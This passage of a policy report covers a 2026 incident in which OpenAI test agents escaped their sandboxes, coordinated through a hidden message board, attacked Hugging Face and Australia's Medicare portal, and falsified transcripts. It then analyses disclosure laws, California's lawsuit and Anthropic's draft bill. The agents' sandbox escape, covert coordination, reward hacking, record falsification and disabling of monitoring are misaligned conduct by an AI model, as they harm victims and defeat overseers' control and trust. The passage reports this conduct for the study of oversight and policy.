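| Google's Gemini test | May | – | – | September, from a press report that Google confirmed | 3 to 5 months |
| UK AI Security Institute's test runs | – | – | – | From the institute | About a week |

The Hugging Face delays are counted from July 11. The Medicare dates are in Australian time (it was still June 18 in the United States), and a dash means a date is missing.

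### Hugging Face noticed before OpenAI did

Hugging Face runs a website where people share AI models and datasets. The public first heard of the attack on it from the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), which it posted on July 16, a few days after detecting the intrusion. An autonomous AI system had taken many thousands of actions over a weekend. The company had informed the police but did not know which model was behind the attack. It wrongly suggested that the model was either a commercial one with its safeguards bypassed or a freely downloadable one.

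This gap in its knowledge may have caused practical problems. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, their safety filters blocked the requests because the logs were full of real attack commands. Its staff switched to GLM-5.2, a model they could run on their own machines. OpenAI later gave Hugging Face special access to its models for security work, but by then Hugging Face had begun containing the damage.

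OpenAI was a Hugging Face customer, and the news worried it. It contacted Hugging Face on July 17 to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data, according to Emily Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. The programmer Simon Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, dates this contact to July 16, based on a talk OpenAI gave at the Black Hat security conference.

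On July 19 a security alert at OpenAI flagged odd activity on its network. Investigators found Hugging Face passwords and keys among the material OpenAI's agents had collected, and the next day they asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face replied that it already had, because the attackers had used them. OpenAI learned from this reply that its own agents were the attackers, as Willison recounts, and announced it on July 21.

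OpenAI would probably have made the connection even if Hugging Face had kept quiet, since the stolen credentials led it there anyway. But the public would then have depended on OpenAI alone for the news. Because Hugging Face had already published, OpenAI could decide how much to explain but could no longer keep the attack secret.

### Warnings that stayed inside OpenAI

OpenAI had been testing its agents on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises. Each agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer with no direct internet access. In these tests, agents also had no permitted way to contact each other. However, they could install software through Artifactory, a package store on OpenAI's network. Agents learned to leave each other messages there and to make Artifactory fetch things from the internet.

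OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) dates the first message to May 12 and the first unintended internet access to May 26, both during training. In late May, about six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, an internal team noticed an agent using the message board and also noticed some of the forbidden internet access.

A second chance came on June 27, two weeks before the attack, when a monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced it to agents using the message board to move through the network. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the on-call staff decided the evaluation did not need to stop. On July 4 the agents' activity crashed Artifactory. The security team opened an incident the next day, fixed the vulnerability it had found and rebuilt the service, which happened to erase the message board. By July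 8 the tests were running again, and the agents had built a new board.

OpenAI writes that the leaders handling the July 5 incident did not understand the significance of the message board or even know it existed. At least some of their colleagues knew about it. Metz and Stone report in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack* that OpenAI "knew as far back as late May" that its models were reaching the internet. Whether that is fair depends on whether a company knows what one of its teams knows, since the people who could have used the information apparently did not have it. This looks like the kind of unintended information loss Tullock described.

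OpenAI had also not switched on its monitoring of models' written reasoning for these tests. It estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The estimate is plausible, but OpenAI made it after learning what to look for, and Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor.

For the most severe alerts, OpenAI now expects responders to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. Such a rule might have stopped the evaluation in June, though it might have made no difference if the staff on duty didn't consider the alert severe.

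### How the account changed between July and August

In its first account, on July 21, OpenAI (2026) attributed the break-in to a combination of its models, which had been "hyperfocused on finding a solution for ExploitGym" and had stolen test answers from Hugging Face's database. OpenAI did not say how many agents were involved, or mention the message board or the warnings since May. It called its findings preliminary, and may not yet have connected the earlier signs with the attack. Still, OpenAI wrote that its "security team discovered this anomalous activity internally" without saying that this happened about a week after the attack.

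The companies released further details gradually. On July 24, Fortune (2026) noted that neither company had disclosed the exact date of the attack, while executives at AI companies were calling for details. A few days later, Hugging Face gave the dates in a 23-page post-mortem. Fortune reported that OpenAI published a seven-point update alongside it. In the update, OpenAI identified Artifactory as its models' way out of the sandbox and disclosed that they had also used four accounts on other services. On August 5, at Black Hat, OpenAI's staff described the message board and traced it back to May.

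OpenAI published its full technical report on August 26, more than six weeks after the attack. Two outside groups, the evaluator METR and the research organisation Redwood Research, published a separate investigation the same day, titled *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined about 1,300 transcripts of agents' work and a copy of the message board. They found that roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of those agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. Around 95% of the agents were copies of an unreleased research model, and the rest were GPT-5.6 Sol.

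The investigators also corrected the earlier account of the agents' motive. To pass an ExploitGym exercise, an agent has to break into a program through a specified flaw and retrieve a secret string called a flag. Some of the exercises were impossible. Within hours of finding each other, the agents worked out how to generate the flag for any exercise without solving it. But they had read the benchmark's published paper and concluded that an automated scorer would check how they got the flag. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how this scorer worked, so they could fool it. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not actually check the method, so this effort could not have improved their scores.

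The difference matters for judging the danger. The July account suggested a model pursuing a narrow goal too hard. By late August, readers could see that hundreds of agents had divided up work, taken assignments from one another and continued even though they often acknowledged in their written reasoning that the attack was out of bounds. A few refused to take part. Agents had also found a way to falsify their own records, so that a transcript showed one command while the computer ran another. About 7% of the transcripts contained small trials of this technique. In the cases the investigators saw, the agents wanted to fool the scorer, not people, but the technique should still worry a company that relies on such transcripts to find out what its agents did.

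OpenAI's own report added details about the extent of the damage. According to Axios, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They had also broken into OpenAI's internal systems, where they could read 956 stored secrets. OpenAI found signs that its training had rewarded some of this behaviour. In one case, an agent that was supposed to recreate a program exploited a flaw to copy the original instead, and received a high reward.

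Both reports had gaps. Forlini noted that OpenAI omitted the exact prompt it gave the agents. The outside investigators partly filled this gap by reporting that the instructions made clear that only the specified flaw counted and that an agent would fail if it used another route. The investigators had to rely heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts, although copies of that model had taken part in the attack. They caught several of its errors, expected that they had missed others, and could not rule out that it had misled them.

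Their agreement with OpenAI did not cover how well the company's safeguards or its own investigation had worked, so the history of missed warnings comes from OpenAI's own account. What that account includes is probably accurate, since it embarrasses OpenAI, but no outsider has established whether it is complete.

### The Medicare portal

OpenAI found its break-in at Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, only because the Hugging Face attack led it to search the records of its earlier training and tests. This is the best-documented of the delays because the government tabled almost 100 pages of emails and text messages in parliament in November. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the sequence of events from them.

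Early on June 19, an OpenAI agent was researching medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from one Australian health agency, it broke into the country's Medicare statistics portal and retrieved both public and non-public data. OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by August 12, after a review covering "billions" of runs. On September 10, OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an address meant for security tips from the public.

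No one has shown the email to be inaccurate. OpenAI wrote that its model had read parts of internal files and settings and had created a small test file on the server. The company said it had found no evidence that the model accessed patients' records, and it offered a briefing. But the email called the matter a "security vulnerability" and went to an inbox where staff would expect such tips. Someone opened it almost 36 hours later, during a daily sweep. The agency's head of information security then gave other executives a "heads-up" about "a potential vulnerability". The weakness was still there when staff confirmed it on September 15, so for nearly three months anyone else who found it could have used it.

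The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of the incident nine days after the email arrived. This part of the delay happened inside the Australian government, but OpenAI contributed to it by writing to a general inbox when it could have chosen a better address. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, an aggregated news story, reports that Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about a week before OpenAI formally told the government. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident weeks earlier, but that does not establish that Altman knew about it.

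The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, made the breach public. On September 24, The News International's *Australia launches urgent AI governance review after OpenAI Medicare hack* (2026) reported that his government had started an urgent review. On September 29, The Queenslander's *OpenAI apologises for Medicare hack, creates task force* (2026) reported OpenAI's apology. The tabled messages show that government staff had worried that OpenAI might announce the breach before they were ready to.

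### What the parliamentary hearing established

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, answered questions from an Australian parliamentary committee on October 6. Altman had declined to appear. Kwon said OpenAI had waited to contact those affected because it wanted to establish more of the facts first. He called the response "not good enough" and said the company had learned that it is better to inform people early, even with partial information. The committee's chair, Jo Briskey, called the incident "utterly unacceptable".

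A two-line message from OpenAI on August 12 could have let Services Australia close the hole a month earlier. The agency needed very little information to start checking its own server, and OpenAI could have sent the details later. Waiting for facts is still a reasonable instinct, since a false alarm would have wasted the agency's time.

At the hearing, OpenAI also disclosed facts it had not volunteered in its email. According to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, the company confirmed that its agents had accessed data, some of it non-public, within at least five federal and state government websites. Kwon agreed with a suggestion that the Medicare breach "might not have been discovered" without OpenAI's email. Unlike in the Hugging Face case, the victim had not noticed the breach, so the developer was the only possible source of the news.

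OpenAI has informed more than 100 organisations worldwide of security incidents involving misaligned agents. Most presumably heard in private, since the table above lists only a handful of victims. On July 28, OpenAI had written of a "small number of cases" in which models used exposed credentials on other services. That count was explicitly provisional and may cover different things, but anyone who stopped following the story in July would have badly underestimated how often such incidents happen.

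More cases may emerge. OpenAI is reviewing its agents' tests back to November 2025, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). The company says searching about 50 petabytes of data costs it more than $500,000 a day. Kwon told the committee that OpenAI had found no further cases involving Australian websites.

### Anthropic, Google and a faster example

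Anthropic disclosed on July 30 that its models had breached three organisations during tests dating back to April. Anadolu Agency, in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026), reported that the tests were misconfigured and that a malicious software package made by one model, Mythos 5, had run on 15 systems. The misconfiguration explains how the agents got out, but not why the news took three months or more to become public. Without knowing when Anthropic first learned of the breaches, nobody can tell how much of that time it was unaware of them.

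The announcement came nine days after OpenAI's admission. Axios noted that Meta also said, in the weeks after the Hugging Face attack, that one of its models had hacked real systems. The timing suggests that one company's disclosure led others to check their own records more closely, or made staying silent seem riskier. Either effect would be a benefit of publication that individual companies have little reason to consider.

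Google confirmed in September that an incident had occurred in a May test of its Gemini model, after the press had reported it. A journalist therefore determined when the public found out. Google might have disclosed the incident later anyway, but its confirmation is no evidence that it would have.

The UK AI Security Institute published its report about a week after the test runs it covered. Comparing the two is somewhat unfair to OpenAI, because the institute knew which runs to examine and has no product to sell or customers to reassure. The difficulty of finding one break-in among billions of runs can excuse much of OpenAI's delay before August 12, but not the 29 days that followed. By then OpenAI had found the incident and only had to tell one agency about it, yet this took about four times as long as the institute needed for a whole report.

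### Finding out late and telling late

In the Medicare case, OpenAI took 83 days to tell the Australian government about the break-in. The first 54 passed before OpenAI had documented it, and the other 29 came after. If a law had required OpenAI to notify the victim within three days of discovery, the government would have heard after 57 days, which is still slow. Such a law would have changed nothing in the Hugging Face case, because OpenAI contacted the victim on the day it identified its agents.

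To detect incidents faster, developers need monitors that run during internal tests as well as on released products. They also need someone with the authority to stop a test when an alert comes in, and a way for a team that sees something strange in May to reach the people investigating a crash in July. Once a developer knows about an incident, it can report it sooner if it has a deadline, a named recipient and permission to send an incomplete report. A government that wants quick warnings also needs to read emailed reports promptly.

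Anthropic's head of safeguards, Dave Orr, told the Australian committee that his company would notify the authorities "within a matter of days, or sooner" if it detected misaligned activity. Because this promise applies only after detection, it offers no protection against an agent that nobody notices for months.

A reporting deadline that starts when a company discovers a break-in can also discourage it from looking for one. OpenAI found the Medicare break-in through a costly review of old records, and a company that never ran such a review would have had nothing to report. Australia seems to have recognised part of this problem. On November 10 Albanese accepted all 18 recommendations of the government's review, and according to HeadTopics, companies that report promptly are expected to receive some protection from penalties. This would reduce the penalties companies risk by reporting honestly,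 but it wouldn't require them to search for break-ins.

The recommendation is more cautious than the headlines. As quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), it is only that the government "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting". The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* quotes Albanese as saying that the recommendations include mandatory reporting, which until then had been at the companies' discretion. Legislation is planned for 2027, but how long companies will have to report is undecided.

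The government published the recommendations but not the review's findings. Much of what the public knows about the nine days inside the Australian government comes from the tabled emails, which the minister released after Senator Fatima Payman asked for them.

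## Disclosure laws in California, New York and the European Union

California already has a law of the kind Australia is planning. Since January 2026, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, has required frontier developers to publish some safety information and to send other information to the state in confidence. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and the European Union has had rules for general-purpose models since August 2025. These laws give companies less say over what to disclose. Under all of them, though, officials learn more than the public does, and California defines a reportable incident so narrowly that the Hugging Face break-in may not count as one.

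### What SB 53 requires

SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. A company that has trained such a model, or started to, is a frontier developer. If the company and its affiliates also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, it is a large frontier developer. Several duties apply only to large frontier developers.

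| What the developer must produce | Who receives it | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework (large developers only) | Everyone | The full text except redactions; any important change, with a reason, within 30 days |
| Transparency report with each new model | Everyone | Basic facts about the model; from large developers, also summaries of risk assessments and their results |
| Summaries of catastrophic risk from internal use (large developers only) | California's Office of Emergency Services, every three months or on another reasonable schedule the developer chooses | Nothing |
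| Critical safety incident report | The same office, within 15 days of discovery | Anonymised, combined information, yearly from 2027 |
| Warning of an incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | A suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours of discovery | Nothing, unless the authority announces it |

SB 53 requires a large developer to write its own safety framework and follow it. The developer must explain in the framework how it sets its danger thresholds and how it manages risks from models it uses internally, but the law doesn't specify where the thresholds should be. This gives companies a reason to promise less, because a lax framework is easy to comply with and a company that falls short of a strict one risks a penalty.

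Outsiders can compare a company's conduct with its published framework and allege a violation of SB 53, but only the attorney general can sue over one. In February 2026 a watchdog group claimed that OpenAI had broken the law with its model GPT-5.3-Codex, which OpenAI denied, according to Fortune's *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim* (2026).

SB 53 requires a developer to publish a transparency report before or at the same time as the release, but the report can contain very little. A smaller frontier developer must give its website, a way to contact it, the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, and the model's intended uses and restrictions. Large developers must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how far they involved outside evaluators. A system card that contains all this is enough, so OpenAI's long card for Astra probably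 goes well beyond what the law requires. The requirement matters more for companies that would otherwise publish late, as Google did with Gemini 2.5 Pro, or not at all.

A developer must publish a transparency report only when it makes a model available to outsiders, and access for testing doesn't count. OpenAI therefore didn't have to publish one for GPT-6.1 Astra, whose release it cancelled after poor results on alignment. OpenAI would send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using the model internally. That is better than telling nobody, but the office must restrict such reports to staff with a specific need to know.

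Neither these summaries nor incident reports are subject to California's public records law, so a journalist cannot use it to obtain them. The Legislature reasoned that releasing the reports might threaten public safety or hamper the response to an incident. This reasoning makes sense while a report describes an unrepaired weakness but less sense after the weakness is repaired, and the exemption has no end date.

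Beginning in 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must send the Legislature and the governor a yearly report on the incidents it has reviewed. The office must anonymise and combine the information, and omit trade secrets and anything that would compromise security. Because there are so few frontier developers, hiding which company was involved may mean removing most of the useful detail. If the office reported that two models had deceived their developers during the year, legislators would learn that such deception happens, but a hospital choosing between AI products would not learn which one to avoid.

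SB 53 also doesn't require anyone to tell the victim. The attorney general and the Office of Emergency Services may pass incident reports to the Legislature, the governor, the federal government and state agencies, but the law doesn't mention affected organisations or foreign governments. OpenAI had documented its agent's break-in at Australia's Medicare portal by August 12. If the break-in had counted as a critical safety incident, OpenAI would have had to report it to California by August 27, two weeks before it emailed the Australian agency. SB 53 would not have required OpenAI or California to warn Australia in the meantime.

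### Whether the Hugging Face break-in counts

SB 53 required OpenAI to report the Hugging Face break-in to the state only if the break-in fits at least one of the four kinds of critical safety incident listed in the law.

The first is accessing or changing a frontier model's weights without authorisation, or stealing them, but it counts only if someone dies or suffers bodily injury as a result. Weights are the numbers, adjusted in training, that determine how a model behaves. OpenAI's agents broke into servers and copied private code, but nobody has reported an injury, so this clause doesn't apply. The law's section protecting employees who report dangers uses a wider definition, which includes theft of weights that causes property damage. An employee could therefore be legally protected for reporting a theft that the company doesn't have to report.

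The second kind is harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised. Parts of the definition of catastrophic risk fit the break-in closely, since they cover a cyberattack that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight and a model that evades its developer's control. But the risk must also be of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. A fall in a company's share price doesn't count as damage. A lawyer could argue that a smaller harm is enough if the same behaviour might have caused a catastrophe, but the more natural reading is that the catastrophe has to happen first.

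The third kind is loss of control that causes death or bodily injury. OpenAI lost control of its agents, but again nobody was hurt.

The fourth kind requires no injury or damage. It applies when a model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. The agents came close to meeting this definition when they built a hidden message board and found a way to falsify their own records. Deception in a test designed to provoke it is exempt, but the ExploitGym exercises were meant to test hacking, not deception of OpenAI. However, Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents were trying to fool an automated scorer, not people, and OpenAI could argue that a scorer is neither a control nor a monitor. The law also doesn't specify how much the risk must increase to count as material.

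A case that became public later is a stronger candidate for this clause. In early October, OpenAI reported that agents it was using internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). If they did so deceptively during ordinary work, the only remaining question would be whether this increased catastrophic risk. Incident reports are confidential, so outsiders cannot find out from the state whether OpenAI reported either case.

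The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz cites the attack on Hugging Face to argue that thresholds of this size are too high. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, he writes that without $1 billion in damage or 50 deaths the attack "would not trigger anything", even though any reasonable person would accept that a company should have to report it. This is slightly too strong for SB 53, because its clause on deception might require a report. His broader point still holds, because a company's duty to report hundreds of agents attacking another company for days should not depend on a debatable reading of one clause.

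A lower threshold would be most useful for incidents that come before a serious one. A team at OpenAI had noticed the message board and some of the forbidden internet access in late May. If the law had covered any agent that gets out of its test environment, a report would have been due around the middle of June. Even if the Office of Emergency Services had done nothing with it, somebody at OpenAI would have had to establish what had happened and write it down, and the managers who restarted the tests in July might then have known about the message board. The team would have had to recognise that what it had seen was reportable, which a simple rule makes more likely.

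Very low thresholds also carry a risk, because officials could overlook a serious report among thousands of trivial ones. Agents regularly try things that fail, such as opening a blocked website. A rule limited to agents that gain unauthorised access to someone's system would exclude most of these attempts. OpenAI has admitted to about 80 losses of control, and an office that received 80 reports in a year could read all of them.

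On November 18, 2026, California issued recommendations for wider incident reporting. They don't change what companies must do, because SB 53 itself defines a critical safety incident and the Legislature would have to amend that definition. The law requires California's Department of Technology to advise each year on whether the definitions that determine which models and companies it covers are out of date, but this requirement doesn't extend to the definition of a critical safety incident.

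### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

Two days before those recommendations, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court. Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* describes the suit as the first by a state over the cyberattacks.

IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) describes the state's two claims. The first is based on California's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The state alleges that OpenAI made misleading statements about the safety of its testing and allowed its agents to enter other organisations' systems. The second is public nuisance, which means harm to a community or a considerable number of people. Neither claim is based on SB 53 itself, although breaking another statute can count as an unlawful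 practice under the Unfair Competition Law.

Bonta wants the court to order changes in how OpenAI tests its models and to make it give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. He also asks for $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If the court counted only 80 incidents and the two named defendants, OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group, the total would be $400,000, a very small sum for OpenAI. A court might count violations differently and reach a larger total, but an order to change OpenAI's testing would probably affect the company much more.

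According to the complaint, OpenAI reported more than 80 cases to the attorney general's office in which it had lost control of its agents during testing. IBTimes UK points out that these are the company's own reports, not 80 separately confirmed cyberattacks, though Bonta's description of the Hugging Face attack as "only one of 80 known incidents" could suggest 80 similar attacks. Some of the cases may have been minor. Nobody outside OpenAI can say how many because, according to the attorney general's account in The Vanguard's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026), the company has not answered the office's detailed questions about them.

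Bonta's office had opened a formal investigation in September and later served OpenAI with a subpoena. The California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026) also invited anyone who knew of similar incidents to come forward. According to the complaint, quoted in Johnson's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (2026), OpenAI sent back "a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts that the state considers self-serving, and a few dozen partly redacted messages to outsiders. If that is accurate, a state with the power to demand documents had received little more than the public had. A regulator that relies on voluntary briefings would presumably do no better.

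OpenAI rejects this account. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the company had not stonewalled and had briefed the attorney general's office several times (Myrow, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform*). He added that OpenAI had found no other incident as severe as the one at Hugging Face, and that the suit appeared to single it out for a problem every major AI lab has identified. The other companies' break-ins support his last point, but they don't rebut the allegation that OpenAI misled the public.

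The state also alleges that OpenAI "knowingly" developed advanced models without adequate safeguards. According to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, the complaint accuses OpenAI of promising strict controls and constant oversight while ignoring or missing signs that its agents had escaped. Whether OpenAI ignored the signs or missed them could be important. OpenAI says that some employees saw the warnings, but that those who decided to continue the tests didn't understand them.

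Daniel Ho, a Stanford law professor, told Myrow that discovery in the lawsuit, when each side can demand the other's documents, might produce a fuller account of what happened. The public might then see internal messages that no system card or incident report would include. But discovery is slow, courts can seal documents, and a settlement before trial could leave most of the material private.

Lawsuits may also discourage openness. The Associated Press reports that Bonta's complaint cites OpenAI's announcement that agents had disabled monitoring and its research finding that more capable models are harder to supervise. Lawyers at other companies will notice that such statements can become evidence. SB 53 does not protect a company that reports honestly from other claims, whereas Australia is considering protection from penalties. Publishing less is also risky, since California is suing over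 alleged concealment as well. Still, a cautious lawyer may think that a brief admission without details is the safest choice.

The case is at an early stage, and no court has ruled on any of the allegations. Bonta wrote about the suit in his weekly newsletter on November 22. Reuters' *California AG Bonta filed lawsuit against OpenAI over model security, public safety* reported on the newsletter but mentioned no new step in court.

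### New York and the European Union

New York's RAISE Act, as amended, uses much of the wording of California's SB 53. Both laws require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, but New York gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, while California gives them 15 days. The New York reports go to a new office within the state's Department of Financial Services, and penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The shorter deadline is valuable when others can still protect themselves, but it doesn't help with incidents that fall below the reporting threshold or that the developer hasn't discovered.

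The European Union's AI Act relies more on a regulator that reads detailed documents. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk, meaning risk of large-scale harm, if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's cut-off. The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold. The provider must also assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office without undue delay.

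A Code of Practice, published in July 2025, explains how companies can meet these duties. Signing it is voluntary, but companies that don't sign have to show in some other way that they comply. Signatories send the AI Office their safety framework and a model report, normally by the time they put the model on the European market. In the model report, the company describes the model and the risks it identified, how it tested and reduced them, and why it considers the remaining risk acceptable. The company also has to include any available reports from outside evaluators. The AI Office may therefore receive a document closer to the internal Safeguards Report that OpenAI's leadership used than to the public summary in the system card.

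The public gets much less information than the regulator does. Under the code, companies publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports only where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, and they can leave out sensitive information. Officials must keep business secrets confidential. A European will probably learn more about Astra's dangers from OpenAI's website than from the regulator.

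Under the code, companies have 2 days to file a first report on a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 days for a death, and 15 days for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. The time starts when the company becomes aware that its model was involved. The company updates its report at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and sends a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

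In Europe, a single death can be enough to require a report, whereas California's definition of catastrophic risk requires more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The Hugging Face break-in looks like a serious cybersecurity breach, so the European reporting deadline would have been July 25, five days after OpenAI identified its agents as the attackers. The AI Act applies to companies that put models on the European market, which complicates the case because most of the agents were copies of an unreleased model. But the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which weakens any argument that the rules didn't apply at all.

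The duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2, 2025, although models already on the market by then have until August 2027. The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2, 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, restrict or withdraw a model, and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Requests for documents can remain private, so if there were no public fines, outsiders could not tell whether the Commission was active or how well it was doing its job.

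### Cost, conflicting rules and paperwork

Companies and their lobbyists object that disclosure laws cost money and take safety staff away from safety work. This objection is fairer for small companies than for the large developers that SB 53 mainly targets, which already produce long system cards that the law accepts. The laws don't seem to have put investors off. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) cites a finding that California attracted $366 billion in AI-related venture capital in 2026, half of it linked to Anthropic and OpenAI. The money might have come under almost any law, but the amount makes it hard to believe that a quarterly summary is a heavy burden.

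The penalties may be too small to matter. One million dollars is at most 0.2% of the yearly revenue of any company that counts as large under SB 53. The maximum penalty for failing to report one incident is about what OpenAI pays for two days of searching its old records for such incidents. Developers may fear bad publicity and lawsuits more than the penalties.

Conflicting rules are a more serious problem. By January 2027, a developer might have to report an incident to New York within 72 hours, to the European Union within 5 days and to California within 15 days, using different definitions. Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill* reports that technology groups say such differences between states create an excessive burden. A company can meet all three deadlines by working to the shortest one and sending similar reports to each office. Contradictory definitions are harder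 to deal with, because a lawyer has to decide whether the same event counts in each place, which takes time during an emergency.

SB 53 partly reduces the overlap between rules. California's Office of Emergency Services can accept compliance with a federal incident-reporting rule in place of the state's own if the federal rule is at least as strict. The law also overrides local ordinances on how developers manage catastrophic risk, so companies do not face a separate law in each city.

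Developers also worry that disclosure will expose trade secrets or help attackers. SB 53 lets them redact published documents for these reasons and for national security, but they must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow. They must also keep the original for five years. These rules would help a court check a redaction later, but they help readers less at the time of release, because the law assigns nobody to compare the two versions and a developer can describe an embarrassing result as a security matter.

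Another objection is that companies may publish documents that satisfy every requirement while telling the reader little. SB 53 allows this to some extent, because it requires summaries without specifying how detailed they should be. It forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except for reasonable statements made in good faith. But a violation would probably be hard to prove in a case like OpenAI's launch announcement for Astra, which played down the decline in monitorability but linked to the full card.

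A formal report can still be useful. In the example based on Dye's theory, developers could hide bad results because outsiders did not know which tests they had run. If a framework commits a company to certain tests, readers can check whether the transparency report covers them all, and can at least ask about any that are missing.

### Anthropic's draft federal bill

A federal law could replace much of this state system. In October 2026 Politico obtained a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating among members of Congress. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the bill would require the largest developers to test their models, publish safety plans and reports on new models, protect whistleblowers and report major incidents to the US Department of Commerce. Registered outside evaluators would have to report an imminent danger within 72 hours. The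 department could stop a model only by persuading a federal judge, and only over an imminent danger that met California's thresholds.

The draft would also override state and local rules on public risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports. Developers would send incident reports to Commerce, and California's and New York's offices would lose their legal right to receive them. The public might notice little change in what companies publish, but a warning that Commerce overlooked or preferred not to act on would no longer reach a second office with its own reasons to take it seriously.

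The draft would close the reporting gap that the Hugging Face incident exposed. In a statement reproduced by Mowshowitz, Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, wrote that the bill requires a report when a model breaks containment and gains access to outside systems. That would cover both the Hugging Face and Medicare incidents without requiring a minimum number of deaths or amount of financial damage. This weakens Mowshowitz's complaint that the attack wouldn't trigger anything, but only for reporting, since the high thresholds remain for the power to block a model. The public would be better informed if wider reports to one federal office are worth more than narrower reports to several states.

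Critics mostly objected to what the states would give up. In an earlier post, *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, Mowshowitz argued that Anthropic wanted to override important state laws in exchange for some transparency and little enforcement. He suspected that the company feared rules against itself more than a government unable to enforce rules against everyone. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in the House of Representatives in the summer. He pointed to the limited power the draft gives officials to write new rules and to stop a model in an emergency.

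Bullock also said that someone who cares about safety might still limit those powers, because a president could use them against an AI company he disliked. Anthropic has reason to worry about this. According to AFP's *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*, the government barred it from the Pentagon in February and made it suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks in June. That risk could justify requiring a judge's approval before officials stop a model. But it doesn't explain why California should stop receiving incident reports, since a state office can't shut down a model by reading a report.

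Anthropic's earlier positions are partly consistent with the draft. When it supported SB 53 in September 2025, it said it would prefer federal rules to a patchwork of state ones, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic supports California's AI law*. In June 2026 it wrote that states should keep full authority to legislate "absent a strong federal law". The dispute is therefore about whether this bill is strong enough to justify preemption. Cimino argued that national standards make sense for public disclosure and incident reporting, and that the draft leaves states free to protect children and whistleblowers and to apply their common law on liability. If that description is accurate, California's nuisance claim against OpenAI could probably survive such a law, but a claim that a company misled people about its safety tests might be harder to defend against preemption.

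Cimino promised changes to the draft. Anthropic planned to clarify that states could set standards for independent evaluators and regulate a company's ability to shut down a model. It was also considering stricter incident reporting, and Cimino conceded that the thresholds probably needed to be reconsidered. He did not offer to let states keep their own incident-reporting rules. On November 5, Baker Botts still described the bill as an early, private draft that would override some state laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting.

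## Exit agreements at OpenAI and the whistleblower protections that followed

Disclosure laws rely on companies to report on themselves. If managers decide that an incident doesn't need to be reported, officials may hear of it only from an employee who disagrees, and that employee has to be free to speak and able to withstand the consequences. In May 2024 the public learned that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to promise not to criticise it, or else lose money they had already earned.

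### What OpenAI asked people to sign

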